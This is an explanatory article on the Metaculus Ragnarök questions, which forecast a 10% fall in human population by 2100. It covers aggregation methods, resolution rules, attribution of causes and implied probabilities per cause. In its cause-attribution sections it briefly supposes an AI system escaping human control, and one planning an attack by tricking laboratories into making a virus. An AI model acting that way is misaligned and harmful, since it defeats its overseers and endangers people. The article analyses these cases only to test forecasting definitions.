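# The Metaculus Ragnarök Questions: Forecasts of a 10% Fall in Human Population, by Cause

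## The Ragnarök questions and how Metaculus combines forecasts

The Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse mythology, is a set of forecasting questions about global catastrophes in this century. Tamay Besiroglu started it in October 2018 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public give probabilities for future events. The main question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any period of five years or less before 2100. Today, a fall of that size would mean losing more than 800 million people. The other questions assume that such a catastrophe happens and are about its cause: AI, nuclear war, engineered organisms, a natural pandemic, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology, or something else.

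### How Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. The site's questions cover science, health, geopolitics and many other subjects, and most are about events a few months or years away. Any user can propose a question. Moderators select and edit proposals, and the site's administrators later decide how each question resolved.

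On a yes-or-no question, a user forecasts by dragging a slider to a probability, and can change or withdraw the forecast at any time until the question closes. The Ragnarök questions close on 1 January 2100, so a forecast from 2018 can still be in place today even if the user never returned.

Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them into one figure. Once the outcome is known, it scores each person for accuracy. Metaculus distinguishes itself from a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome with real or virtual money and the price serves as the forecast. Some groups of questions are tournaments with cash prizes, but a "question series" such as Ragnarök has a leaderboard and no prize money or medals.

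### The overall question and its possible causes

On his Metaculus results page, Besiroglu writes that the dangers facing humanity are not all equal, and that the series aims to analyse the most likely catastrophes and identify "potential causes of our collective demise". So he wanted to compare the risks as well as estimate a total.

The Ragnarök questions split the estimate for each cause into two parts, rather than asking separately whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, whether nuclear war will, and so on. The overall question asks for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Each cause question assumes a catastrophe has happened and asks for the chance that a particular cause was responsible, which is called the cause share. Multiplying the overall forecast by a cause share gives the probability of a catastrophe from that cause.

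The split lets forecasters judge how dangerous the century is separately from where the danger comes from. A person who knows a lot about pathogens may have a firm view on the sources of danger but very little to say about the overall level. But anyone who wants the probability for a single cause has to combine two forecasts, and any error in the overall figure affects every result.

| Question | Number on Metaculus | Opened | Forecasters |
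| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall: a fall of at least 10% from any cause | 1493 | 11 October 2018 | 413 |
| Nuclear war | 1494 | 13 October 2018 | 272 |
| AI | 1495 | 13 October 2018 | 468 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1500 | October 2018 | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 1501 | 13 October 2018 | 175 |
| Engineered organisms | 1502 | 13 October 2018 | 222 |
| Natural pandemics | 8745 | 24 November 2021 | 77 |
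| Other risks | 9050 | 29 December 2021 | 33 |

The counts, which mostly date from 2025, are of people. One person can make many forecasts on the same question, so totals of "predictions" for the series are much higher. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Besiroglu, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), gave a total of more than 3,000 predictions, which Besiroglu later revised to around 5,000.

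The AI question has drawn more forecasters than the overall question on which it depends, and about fourteen times as many as the question on "other risks". Who answers also varies by question, since nobody has to answer the whole set. A commenter who worked with Metaculus pointed this out under Besiroglu's post in May 2021, when readers were trying to add up the forecasts for each cause and compare the sum with the overall forecast. Another commenter there warned that this can make Metaculus forecasts on the same topic fairly inconsistent with one another.

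That exchange also exposed a gap in the original design. For its first three years, the series had questions on five named causes, none of which covered asteroids or natural pandemics. Benjamin Todd, one of the readers, wanted to know how much risk the forecasters saw in unnamed sources, and suggested a question on whether the cause would be something not on the list. Besiroglu opened one that December. The natural pandemic question had opened a month earlier, nearly two years into COVID-19. Both questions opened late, and their forecasts still rest on far fewer people than the forecasts for AI or nuclear war.

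Another set of questions, opened from November 2018 onwards, is about whether each kind of catastrophe would go on to reduce the population by 95% or more.

### What a cause share means

A cause share is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For example, a commuter might think there is a 5% chance that tomorrow's train will be late, and a 60% chance that a signal fault will be to blame if it is. The 60% applies only if the train is late, so the chance that a signal fault will delay tomorrow's train is 60% of 5%, or 3%.

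The cause questions work the same way. A user who enters 25% on the AI question thinks that, if a catastrophe occurs, there is a 25% chance that AI will be the cause. This forecast doesn't include how likely the catastrophe is, so someone who considers one nearly impossible and someone who expects one within twenty years can both enter 25%.

A cause's share can therefore change for reasons largely unrelated to that cause. If forecasters become less worried about nuclear war and change no other views, AI's share should rise, because AI then accounts for more of the remaining risk. A rising AI share is, on its own, only weak evidence that forecasters think AI has become more dangerous.

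Metaculus has a format for conditional forecasts called the "conditional pair". It links two existing questions and collects two probabilities for the second, one in case the first resolves Yes and one in case it resolves No. When the first question resolves, the site cancels the forecasts for the outcome that didn't happen and doesn't score them. The Ragnarök cause questions are instead ordinary yes-or-no questions with an "if" in the title. A user who overlooks the "if" and enters the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 will give a number that is too low. The seven cause shares also need not add up to 100%, because a separate crowd forecasts each one on a separate page.

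### The community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus combines several hundred forecasts, each entered with a slider, into a single number. For the first six years of the series, it used two methods, which could give very different results.

The figure on the question page is the community prediction, which is the median, or middle value, of everyone's current forecasts. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones, so the figure can respond when opinion shifts, even if many of the original forecasters have stopped visiting. By default, the calculation excludes bots.

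Metaculus illustrates the method with three imaginary forecasters. On the first day Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%, halfway between them. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and the community prediction drops to Bailey's 60%, which is now the middle forecast. When Bailey later withdraws, only 80% and 20% remain, and the community prediction drops to 50%. Because the method uses a median, the result depends on which side of the middle each forecast is on, not on how far from the middle it is. If Cedar had said 1% on the second day instead of 20%, the community prediction would still have been 60%, whereas a simple average would have fallen from 53% to 47%.

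This matters for the Ragnarök questions because some of their forecasts are extreme. In late 2024 the median on Besiroglu's climate question was 9% and the mean was 21.5%. So wide a gap means a minority of users had given climate change very high shares. Some of them may have been joking or may have misread the question, in which case it is right that their forecasts have little effect on the median, but a carefully considered forecast of 90% has just as little effect.

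Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence everyone who comes after. The prediction then becomes public, and new forecasters on the Ragnarök questions have been able to see it before making their own forecasts (users can hide it in their settings).

The second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, used a statistical model that weighted each user by past accuracy and corrected for habitual errors, such as a tendency to give probabilities that are too high. According to Besiroglu's essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, the system also "extremized" the result when many forecasters with strong records agreed, pushing the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The usual argument for this is that people who reach the same view from different evidence jointly have more evidence than any one of them. For example,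 if ten good forecasters have separate evidence that an event is unlikely and each gives it a 10% chance, their combined evidence may justify a probability of 4%.

When most good forecasters give a low probability, extremizing lowers the combined forecast further. So if the Metaculus Prediction was below the community prediction on a Ragnarök question, the more accurate forecasters may have been less worried than the rest, or extremizing may have pushed a moderately low consensus down. The published totals do not separate these two effects.

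Few people could see the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open. The commenter from Metaculus explained in 2021 that a user had to reach a high enough "level" on the site and then spend tachyons, the site's internal currency, to unlock the figure for one question. Besiroglu's tables of results used the Metaculus Prediction, so for several years his readers saw different numbers from those that visitors saw on the question pages.

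Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 and now keeps it only as a record in the Aggregation Explorer, a separate tool on the site. The community prediction is now the site's standard forecast, and Metaculus defends its accuracy in *Less Noise, More Truth*, an account of the site's methods.

On ordinary questions, the Metaculus Prediction and the community prediction were about equally accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions.

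The near-tie in Brier scores is very little help in deciding which aggregate to believe when both are low, and it does not show that the two are interchangeable on the Ragnarök questions. The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 9% scores 0.0081 and a forecast of 0.1% scores almost zero, a difference that disappears in an average of around 0.12. Yet someone deciding how much to worry about a catastrophe would care a great deal whether the chance was 9% or 0.1%.

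The community predictions and the Metaculus Predictions differed on these questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post on forecasts of existential risk, reports that the Ragnarök questions imply a 12.16% chance of a population fall of more than 95% by 2100 with the community predictions, and a 3.66% chance with the Metaculus Predictions. Part of that gap comes from multiplying several forecasts together, which compounds the differences between the two sets.

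The Metaculus Prediction and the community prediction could differ by more than that on a single question. In September 2023 Besiroglu's table, which used the Metaculus Prediction, listed the chance of a climate catastrophe as 0.00% after rounding and the chance of an AI catastrophe as 6.16%. The overall forecast must have been at least as high as the figure for AI alone, so the Metaculus Prediction for climate's share must have been under 0.1%. The community prediction on the same question was 9% about a year later.

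Any figure from the series therefore needs to be labeled with the aggregate it comes from, because two figures can both correctly be called "the Metaculus forecast" and still differ several-fold. Comparing a Metaculus Prediction from 2021 with a community prediction from 2025 can also suggest a sharp rise in concern when only the method of combining forecasts has changed.

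## Deciding what would count as a catastrophe, and under which cause

To resolve the Ragnarök questions after a disaster, Metaculus administrators would have to determine whether the population had fallen far enough and, if so, what caused the fall. Measuring the fall is mostly arithmetic, though a 10% fall can require the deaths of more than 10% of people. The cause is harder to determine because several of the causes in the series could easily act together.

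### The rule for the overall question

Tamay Besiroglu's overall question resolves Yes if the human population "decreases by at least 10% in any period of 5 years or less" before 2100. The population includes people on Earth "and possibly elsewhere", so emigration to another planet would presumably not count as a fall.

The rule is based on the number of people alive, not the number of deaths, and it doesn't require any particular event to have caused the fall. Births therefore offset deaths, and a collapse in births can contribute to a catastrophe.

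The five-year limit excludes slow declines. A population has to shrink by about 2.1% a year to lose 10% in five years. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink by only a small fraction of 1% a year. A sudden fall counts even if the population recovers completely ten years later.

The UN estimates the world's population from censuses, surveys and registers of births and deaths, and a disaster of this size would probably wreck those systems in many countries. A fall of 30% would still be obvious, but demographers might need years to tell a fall of 9% from one of 11%.

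### How many deaths a 10% fall would take

By UN estimates, about 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. About 132 million are born each year and about 63 million die. If a disaster killed people within a few weeks, births would have too little time to make a difference, so about 830 million deaths would be enough to reduce the population by a tenth.

A slower disaster has to kill more people, because births keep refilling the population. Over five years at current rates, 660 million people would be born and 315 million would die of ordinary causes, so the population would normally grow by 345 million. The disaster has to cancel that growth and then remove another 830 million people. The general formula is:

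extra deaths needed = 10% of the starting population + births − ordinary deaths

With current figures that comes to 830 + 660 − 315, or about 1,175 million extra deaths. This is 14% of the people alive at the start. (These are round numbers. A disaster would also kill some people who were about to die anyway and some who were about to have children, and these two errors push in opposite directions.)

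Births would probably fall during five years of disaster. China's birth rate fell to little more than half its earlier level during the famine of 1959 to 1961. If births halved worldwide for five years, the extra deaths needed for a 10% fall in population would drop from 1,175 million to about 845 million.

Low fertility could not trigger a Yes without a disaster, though. If nobody had a child for five years, ordinary deaths would reduce the population by 315 million, or about 4%. The UN expects an older population to have roughly 12 deaths a year per 1,000 people by the end of the century, but even at that rate the fall would be only about 6%. So anyone who puts a high probability on the overall question must expect an enormous number of early deaths.

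### Definitions that count deaths instead

Two later projects put similar questions to more carefully chosen groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey whose questions in May and June 2026 covered catastrophes. Both projects use a threshold of 10% and a window of five years, but they do not forecast the same event as Metaculus.

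The XPT's pathogen and nuclear questions don't quite measure a fall in population, because both count deaths and ignore births. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the tournament's definition of a catastrophe from a pathogen as an event that causes the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The nuclear question has nearly the same wording, with nuclear weapons as "the cause of death". Ordinary deaths therefore don't count towards the 10% on either question, so someone who dies of a stroke during a pandemic, and would have died of it anyway, isn't included. The disaster itself has to kill 830 million people within the five years.

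Rose Hadshar summarizes the XPT's threshold for AI more loosely, as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. The tournament's forecasters were still judging deaths that AI would cause, so the same reading makes sense for this threshold.

LEAP's wording is more ambiguous. The test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is whether more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period will "die by the end of that period". Taken literally, that includes deaths from old age, heart disease and car crashes. About 300 million of the people alive today will die within five years if nothing unusual happens (slightly fewer than 315 million, because this excludes babies born in the meantime). The disaster would then have to kill only about 530 million more.

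By 2100, the literal reading would give an even stranger result. Ordinary deaths over five years would come to about 6% of the population, so a disaster that killed around 4% would be enough to reach the 10% threshold.

Elsewhere in the same report, the institute describes a catastrophe "leading to the deaths of more than 10% of the world population", which suggests counting only deaths from the disaster. Most panelists probably had that in mind, since someone asked about a global catastrophe is unlikely to subtract the people who would have died anyway.

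| Definition | Situation | Deaths the disaster must cause, at 2026 figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | All within a few weeks | 0.83 billion |
| Metaculus | Over five years, births as now | 1.18 billion |
| Metaculus | Over five years, births halved | 0.85 billion |
| Metaculus | Over five years, no births at all | 0.52 billion |
| XPT | Any speed up to five years | 0.83 billion |
| LEAP, ordinary deaths excluded | Any speed up to five years | 0.83 billion |
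| LEAP, read literally | Any speed up to five years | 0.53 billion |

The XPT gives a rough idea of how much this could change a forecast, because it asked about engineered pathogens at two death tolls. Williams reports that the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance to one that kills more than 1% of the population and 0.8% to one that kills at least 10%. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore cut the probability by a factor of five. If the probability falls at the same rate between those thresholds and a little beyond them, raising the bar from 10% of the population to 14% would make a catastrophe about a fifth less likely, and lowering it to 6.4% would make one over a third more likely. This estimate is crude, because the two XPT figures come from different stages of the tournament and concern only pathogens. Still, it suggests that differences in definition explain fairly little of a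 fivefold gap between two groups of forecasters.

Metaculus is not fully consistent on this point either. In a companion question about when an AI catastrophe would happen, it defines the catastrophe as one that "claims at least 10% of the human population", which seems to refer to deaths. If an AI disaster killed 900 million people over five years while births continued as now, it would have claimed almost 11% of humanity, but the population would have fallen by only 555 million, or less than 7%. The disaster would count as a catastrophe under the companion question's definition but not under the rule for the overall question.

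The definitions differ much more at the extreme end. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu defines near extinction as a fall of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% fall from today's population would leave about 415 million people, roughly the world population in the late Middle Ages. The XPT's extinction questions require fewer than 5,000 survivors. A researcher at the policy institute RAND notes in *Scientific American* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. Metaculus would count that as near extinction, but the XPT would not count it as extinction unless the number of survivors later fell below 5,000.

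### Past disasters against the threshold

No disaster in modern times comes close to 10%. The death tolls below are commonly cited estimates, and the older ones are very uncertain.

| Disaster | Deaths | World population at the time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | 25–50 million | About 430 million | 6–12% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million, often given as 50 million | About 1.8 billion | 1–6% |
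| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–85 million | About 2.3 billion | 3–4% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | About 7.8 billion | 0.2% |

These shares make the modern disasters look closer to the threshold than they were, because Metaculus counts the net change in population. Birth rates in the 1940s were high, and the world very probably had more people in 1945 than in 1939 despite the Second World War. A disaster on that scale would therefore be less than a third of the way to a Yes, and might not register as a fall at all. The same is true of COVID-19, since the world's population passed eight billion in November 2022.

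The Black Death is the only one of the four that plausibly meets the definition. It killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, and it also killed people in the Middle East and North Africa. Medieval populations normally grew very slowly, so births did little to offset the losses. Historians have no firm figures for the deaths outside Europe or for the world's population at the time, so it is uncertain whether the total passed 10% of humanity.

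The five-year window excludes slower catastrophes. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics, war and enslavement there may have killed roughly a tenth of the world's population, but over about a century, and no five-year period would have come near the 10% threshold.

Large losses in one region have been more common than large losses worldwide. According to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as much as half of their people. The organization worries that advanced biotechnology could make a death rate of more than 50% possible across the whole world at once. Several of the XPT's teams gave the historical record less weight. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics happened when an existing disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the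 Americas. In a world as connected as today's, a comparable death toll would require a disease that was new to everyone.

Forecasters have more historical cases to draw on at lower thresholds. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four natural pandemics in the last hundred years that killed at least a million people: the influenza of 1957–1958, the Hong Kong flu, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. But a million deaths is 0.0118% of the population expected in 2029, and the Ragnarök threshold is about 850 times higher. For pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, the XPT's teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which gives a chance of roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters then forecast a lower chance because medicine has improved.

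In about the past 700 years, only the Black Death may have reduced the human population by 10%. A rate based on that one case gives a chance of about 10% before 2100, which is nearly useless as a forecast because it depends on starting the count just before the Black Death, and because medicine, farming and weapons have changed greatly since then. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts later, using data on epidemics from 1500 to 2023, and finds a downward trend in their deaths as a share of world population. For the causes that dominate the Ragnarök series, such as AI and engineered organisms, there are no past catastrophes to count, so the forecasts have to come mostly from arguments about how technology will develop.

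### The rule for naming a cause

On the AI question, a catastrophe counts if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", so AI has to be the main cause. "Deployment" covers an AI system that escapes human control, but it could also cover one that kills people on its owner's orders.

The question's title is narrower than its rule. Under the title, users forecast whether the catastrophe will be due to an AI "failure-mode", and a weapon that works as intended hasn't failed. Users may therefore differ on whether to include deliberate misuse, depending on whether they follow the title or the rule. Some Metaculus questions about smaller AI disasters require the system to behave unexpectedly, but the word "deployment" in this rule does not. The rule decides the outcome, so misuse should probably count.

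The causes in the other titles leave similar gaps:

| Cause named in the title | A doubtful case |
| --- | --- |
| An artificial intelligence failure-mode | Terrorists use a working AI system |
| Nuclear war | Terrorists set off a bomb, with no war |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | An unmodified virus escapes from a laboratory |
| Naturally occurring pandemics | The same escaped virus |
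| Human-made climate change or geoengineering | Smoke from burning cities cools the planet |
| A nanotechnology failure-mode | An AI system designs the nanomachines |
| Other risks | Two disasters together cross the threshold |

The biotechnology question seems to be mainly about weapons. An abstract of the Metaculus text describes a synthetic organism, engineered as a biological weapon, that causes a pandemic after its release. An unmodified virus that escapes from a laboratory doesn't fit that description, but few people would call the resulting pandemic naturally occurring.

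The XPT has a more precise test, at least for nuclear weapons. Its organizers counted deaths if nuclear weapons were their "direct or proximate cause", and defined a proximate cause with a but-for test, an idea from law. Nuclear weapons are a proximate cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement within the previous year. To apply the test, the organizers suggest imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the disaster would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause. If reasonable people still disagree about what happened, a panel of experts decides.

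A but-for test can pick out more than one cause. If a spark ignites leaking gas, both the spark and the leak pass, because the explosion needed both. The word "principally" in the Metaculus rule is stricter, because a disaster can have only one main cause. But somebody has to decide which cause mattered more, and often no fact settles that. The titles of the other cause questions use "due to", which allows more than one cause, since it is normal to say that an explosion was due to both a leak and a spark.

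Metaculus has also hosted a question on whether AI will cause human extinction, which uses a version of the XPT's test with AI in place of nuclear weapons. With a version for each cause, readers can apply both to mixed cases and compare the results with those from the Ragnarök wording. *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, looked for nearer-term events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause extinction.

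### An engineered pathogen designed with AI

Suppose a small cult wants to kill as many people as possible. None of its members could design a dangerous virus alone, but an AI model guides them through the work. They make the virus, release it, and a billion people die within a year.

The biotechnology question should resolve Yes, since a bioengineered organism caused the deaths. The AI question could resolve either way. The cult could not have made the virus without the model, but people chose the goal, did the laboratory work and released the virus, and the model was one tool among several. Most administrators would probably decide that the attack resulted principally from the cult and its virus. If an AI system had instead planned the attack and tricked laboratories into making the same virus, the case for AI as the main cause would be much stronger.

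The but-for test gives a firmer answer in the cult's case, because without the AI model there would have been no attack. But if the cult keeps the virus in a freezer for 18 months before releasing it, the AI's involvement falls outside the one-year limit, unless the year is counted back from when the virus was made instead of when it was released.

The XPT had a gap here too. Williams suggests that experts may have been thinking of an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen, which the tournament's bioweapons questions might not have covered. Those questions were about attacks by states and non-state actors, and it isn't clear that an AI system counts as either.

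Evidence of the cause may also be hard to find. For *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, a question about events before 2030, the RAND Forecasting Initiative would accept a credible admission from whoever engineered the pathogen. Without one, it would look for reputable sources that consider engineering highly likely, probably on the basis of genetic analysis. Such analysis might show that someone had altered a virus, but it would be much less likely to show which software had helped. Investigators might well miss AI's part in the attack unless they found the cult's computers.

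The XPT's organizers allowed possible laboratory leaks to count as fractions of an event. If experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak began with a leak, it counted as 0.3 of an event. Metaculus resolves each cause question as Yes or No, so if the origin were disputed, the administrators would have to choose one answer or annul the question.

### A nuclear war set off by an AI error

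Suppose a country uses AI to analyze its satellite warnings, and the system mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile launch. Soviet satellites made this mistake in 1983, but the officer on duty decided it was a false alarm. This time the commanders believe the warning and fire. The other side fires back, and more than 10% of humanity dies.

This almost certainly counts under the nuclear war question. It also fits the title of the AI question better than the cult's virus does, because the AI system actually failed. It is less clear whether the deaths resulted "principally" from its deployment. The false alarm started the war, but the war could kill so many people only because two countries had thousands of warheads ready to launch.

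Under the XPT's test, nuclear weapons are a cause, because nobody would have died if the missiles had failed. Under the AI version of the test, the false alarm is also a cause if the two countries were otherwise at peace. If they were already fighting and close to using nuclear weapons, the nuclear war might have happened anyway, and AI would no longer count as a cause.

Many people who worry about AI have this overlap between causes in mind. When the XPT's forecasters discussed how AI could cause a catastrophe, the mechanisms they listed included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains. In a forum discussion of the *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, one commenter argued that many, perhaps most, routes from AI to extinction go through other disasters such as pandemics, nuclear war or a failure of food production. Another guessed that AI might be linked to most of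 the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so, but admitted having no great basis for the guess.

LEAP's panelists disagreed about the same thing in 2026. Their survey used the phrase "AI-related catastrophe", which is looser than Metaculus's "principally". Some who assigned AI a large share of the total risk thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI was hard to picture. Others saw dangers such as nuclear war as substantial with or without AI. Two panelists could agree on how likely a nuclear war is and still give different numbers for AI, because only one of them would count the war as AI-related.

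### A famine after a nuclear exchange

In a third kind of disaster, a nuclear war kills 100 million people directly, about 1% of humanity. Smoke from burning cities then blocks sunlight, harvests fail around the world, and another 900 million people starve over the next four years.

Under the XPT's rules, deaths in a nuclear winter count in the same way as deaths from the explosions, even if the explosions alone would have killed far fewer than 10% of people. Some doubt remains about the one-year limit, because the worst of the famine could come two or three years after the war. The organizers use nuclear winter as an example, which suggests that the year should be counted back from the start of the disaster rather than from each death.

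If smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war caused a famine, most people on Metaculus would attribute the famine to nuclear war. A strict reading of the climate question might also include it, because people would have caused the change in climate. Besiroglu surely didn't intend that, and it's more natural to read the question as being about greenhouse warming.

This case is harder to judge because Metaculus counts the net change in population. The war and famine together kill a billion people, which is enough for the XPT. If births continued as now, the population would fall by about 655 million, or 8%, and Metaculus would not record a catastrophe. But births would probably drop steeply during a worldwide famine, and a drop of about a quarter would bring the fall to 10%. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), a scholarly review, treats both the likelihood of nuclear war and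 its consequences as highly uncertain, and the number of births afterward is uncertain too.

If a new disease also spread among the starving survivors of a nuclear war, the war might kill 6% of humanity and the disease 5%. A but-for test would assign all of these deaths to nuclear weapons if the disease would not have spread so far in peacetime. If it would have spread as far anyway, neither cause reaches 10% alone. The XPT's organizers had forecasters estimate total risk separately instead of adding up the causes, so a combination like this could still count towards the total. On Metaculus, the overall question could resolve Yes with no obvious main cause, and "other risks" might be the administrators' least bad choice.

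The century could also contain more than one catastrophe. A commenter on Besiroglu's post gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The cause questions don't appear to be limited to the first catastrophe, so the questions for both causes could resolve Yes. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give cause shares that add up to more than 100%.

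## Calculating a probability for each cause

As a formula, the rule for combining the overall forecast with a cause share is:

P(catastrophe from a cause) = P(catastrophe) × P(that cause, given a catastrophe)

Multiplying the forecast on the overall question by the forecast on a cause's question gives that cause's implied probability. At one point in 2025, the community prediction was 33% on the overall question and 40% on the AI question, so the implied probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.33 × 0.40 = 13.2%.

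The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what to enter on the AI question by dividing the probability of a catastrophe from AI by the probability of one from any cause. Someone who thinks the chances are 5% from AI and 20% from any cause would enter 25%. Someone who thinks they are 10% from AI and 5% from any cause would have to enter 200%, so at least one of the two beliefs must be wrong.

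Multiplying also compounds errors. If the overall forecast and AI's share are each 1.5 times what they should be, the implied probability for AI is 2.25 times what it should be. But an error in the overall forecast multiplies every cause's probability by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the causes compare. If AI's share is 35% and nuclear war's is 26%, AI is about a third more likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, whether the overall chance is 30% or 3%.

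### How widely the AI forecasts vary

The 33% and 40% are both middle forecasts, and individual users disagreed widely. On the overall question, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 14% to 52%. On the AI question, the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%.

Multiplying the two lower quartiles gives 2.1%, and multiplying the two upper quartiles gives 39%. The range between these products doesn't necessarily contain half of the forecasters' implied probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because a person can be above the lower quartile on one question and still have a product below 2.1%. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe and a 3% share to AI has an implied probability of 1.5%.

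The true spread depends on how people's answers to the two questions are correlated. If ranking users by how likely they think a catastrophe is gives the same order as ranking them by the share they give AI, then 2% to 39% contains the middle half. If the two answers are unrelated, the range contains more than half.

A rough estimate of the difference can be made by assuming that the two answers are unrelated and that forecasts on each question are spread evenly between each point and the next, where the points are 0%, the published quartiles and median, and 100%. The median product is then a little under 10%, instead of 13.2%. About two-thirds of the products lie between 2% and 39%, and the middle half lies between about 3% and 25%.

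Either assumption could be closer to the truth. People who expect powerful and dangerous AI soon have a reason to give high answers to both questions. People who expect a nuclear war also have a reason to give a high overall forecast, but they would give AI a low share.

Even with the right spread, the quartiles would measure how much forecasters disagree with each other, not the forecast's margin of error. If every forecaster predicted 13%, the range would be zero, but the forecast could still be badly wrong.

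### Multiplying two medians

The 13.2% has a related problem, because the product of two medians is not always the median of the products. Three invented forecasters show how far apart these can be:

| Forecaster | Chance of a catastrophe | AI's share | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Eli | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Farah | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Median | 30% | 35% | 3.5% |

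Multiplying the medians in the first two columns gives a 10.5% chance of an AI catastrophe. But the middle forecaster, Dana, puts the chance at 3.5%, and nobody in the group has an estimate close to 10.5%.

The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose the three people swap their AI shares, so that Dana says 10%, Eli says 80% and Farah says 35%. The medians in the first two columns are still 30% and 35%, so their product is still 10.5%. But the three products are now 1%, 24% and 21%, and their median is 21%. The same six numbers can give a median product of 3.5% or 21%, depending on who entered which.

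On the real questions, many people have not made both of the forecasts that need to be multiplied. In autumn 2024, 347 people had answered the overall question and 368 had answered the AI question, so at least 21 had said how likely AI was to be the cause without saying how likely a catastrophe was.

Switching from medians to means doesn't solve this. The product of two means equals the mean of the products only if the two sets of answers are uncorrelated. In the table above, the product of the means, 33.3% and 41.7%, is 13.9%, but the mean of the three products is 18.2%. The choice between mean and median also affects the result. In autumn 2024, the real medians of 30% and 35% gave 10.5% for AI, while the means of 36.1% and 40.2% gave 14.5%.

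A better method is to multiply each person's two forecasts and then combine the results. This preserves the full spread of opinion, including any correlation between the two answers, until the last step. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues more broadly for analyzing uncertainty systematically in this area, where precise measurement is rare. But with only the published medians, multiplying them is the best available method, and the result approximates what the typical forecaster thinks.

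### All seven causes in autumn 2024

The calculations use figures from around autumn 2024 because community predictions for all seven causes are available from then. The median on Tamay Besiroglu's overall question was 30%. The table shows this median multiplied by each cause's share, first using the original shares and then using shares scaled down to add up to 100%.

| Cause | Forecasters | Share | Implied probability | Scaled share | Implied probability after scaling |
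| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 368 | 35% | 10.5% | 27.9% | 8.4% |
| Engineered organisms | 219 | 27% | 8.1% | 21.5% | 6.4% |
| Nuclear war | 244 | 26% | 7.8% | 20.7% | 6.2% |
| Other risks | 30 | 20.6% | 6.2% | 16.4% | 4.9% |
| Natural pandemics | 72 | 9% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 261 | 5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 175 | 3% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
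| Total | | 125.6% | 37.7% | 100% | 30% |

(The last two columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The shares add up to about 126%, so scaling them to 100% means dividing each by 1.256. This lowers every implied probability by about a fifth and leaves the order of the causes unchanged. The probability for AI falls from 10.5% to 8.4%.

The readings are from different dates. The AI figure on Metaculus dates from about September 2024 and the figure for engineered organisms from about November. The climate share changed most in that time, rising from 5% in September to 9% late in the year. If the table used 9%, the shares would add up to about 130%, and AI's scaled figure would be 8.1%.

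Forecasters also disagree more about some of the smaller causes than about others. On Metaculus, half of the nanotechnology forecasters gave probabilities between 1% and 5%, while half of the natural pandemic forecasters gave probabilities between 5% and 17%.

Most of the excess comes from the two questions that opened late. The five original causes add up to 96%, which would leave 4% for everything else, but forecasters on the later questions gave 9% to natural pandemics and 20.6% to other risks. According to Metaculus, the 20.6% figure comes from only 30 people, half of whom gave forecasts between 10% and 25%.

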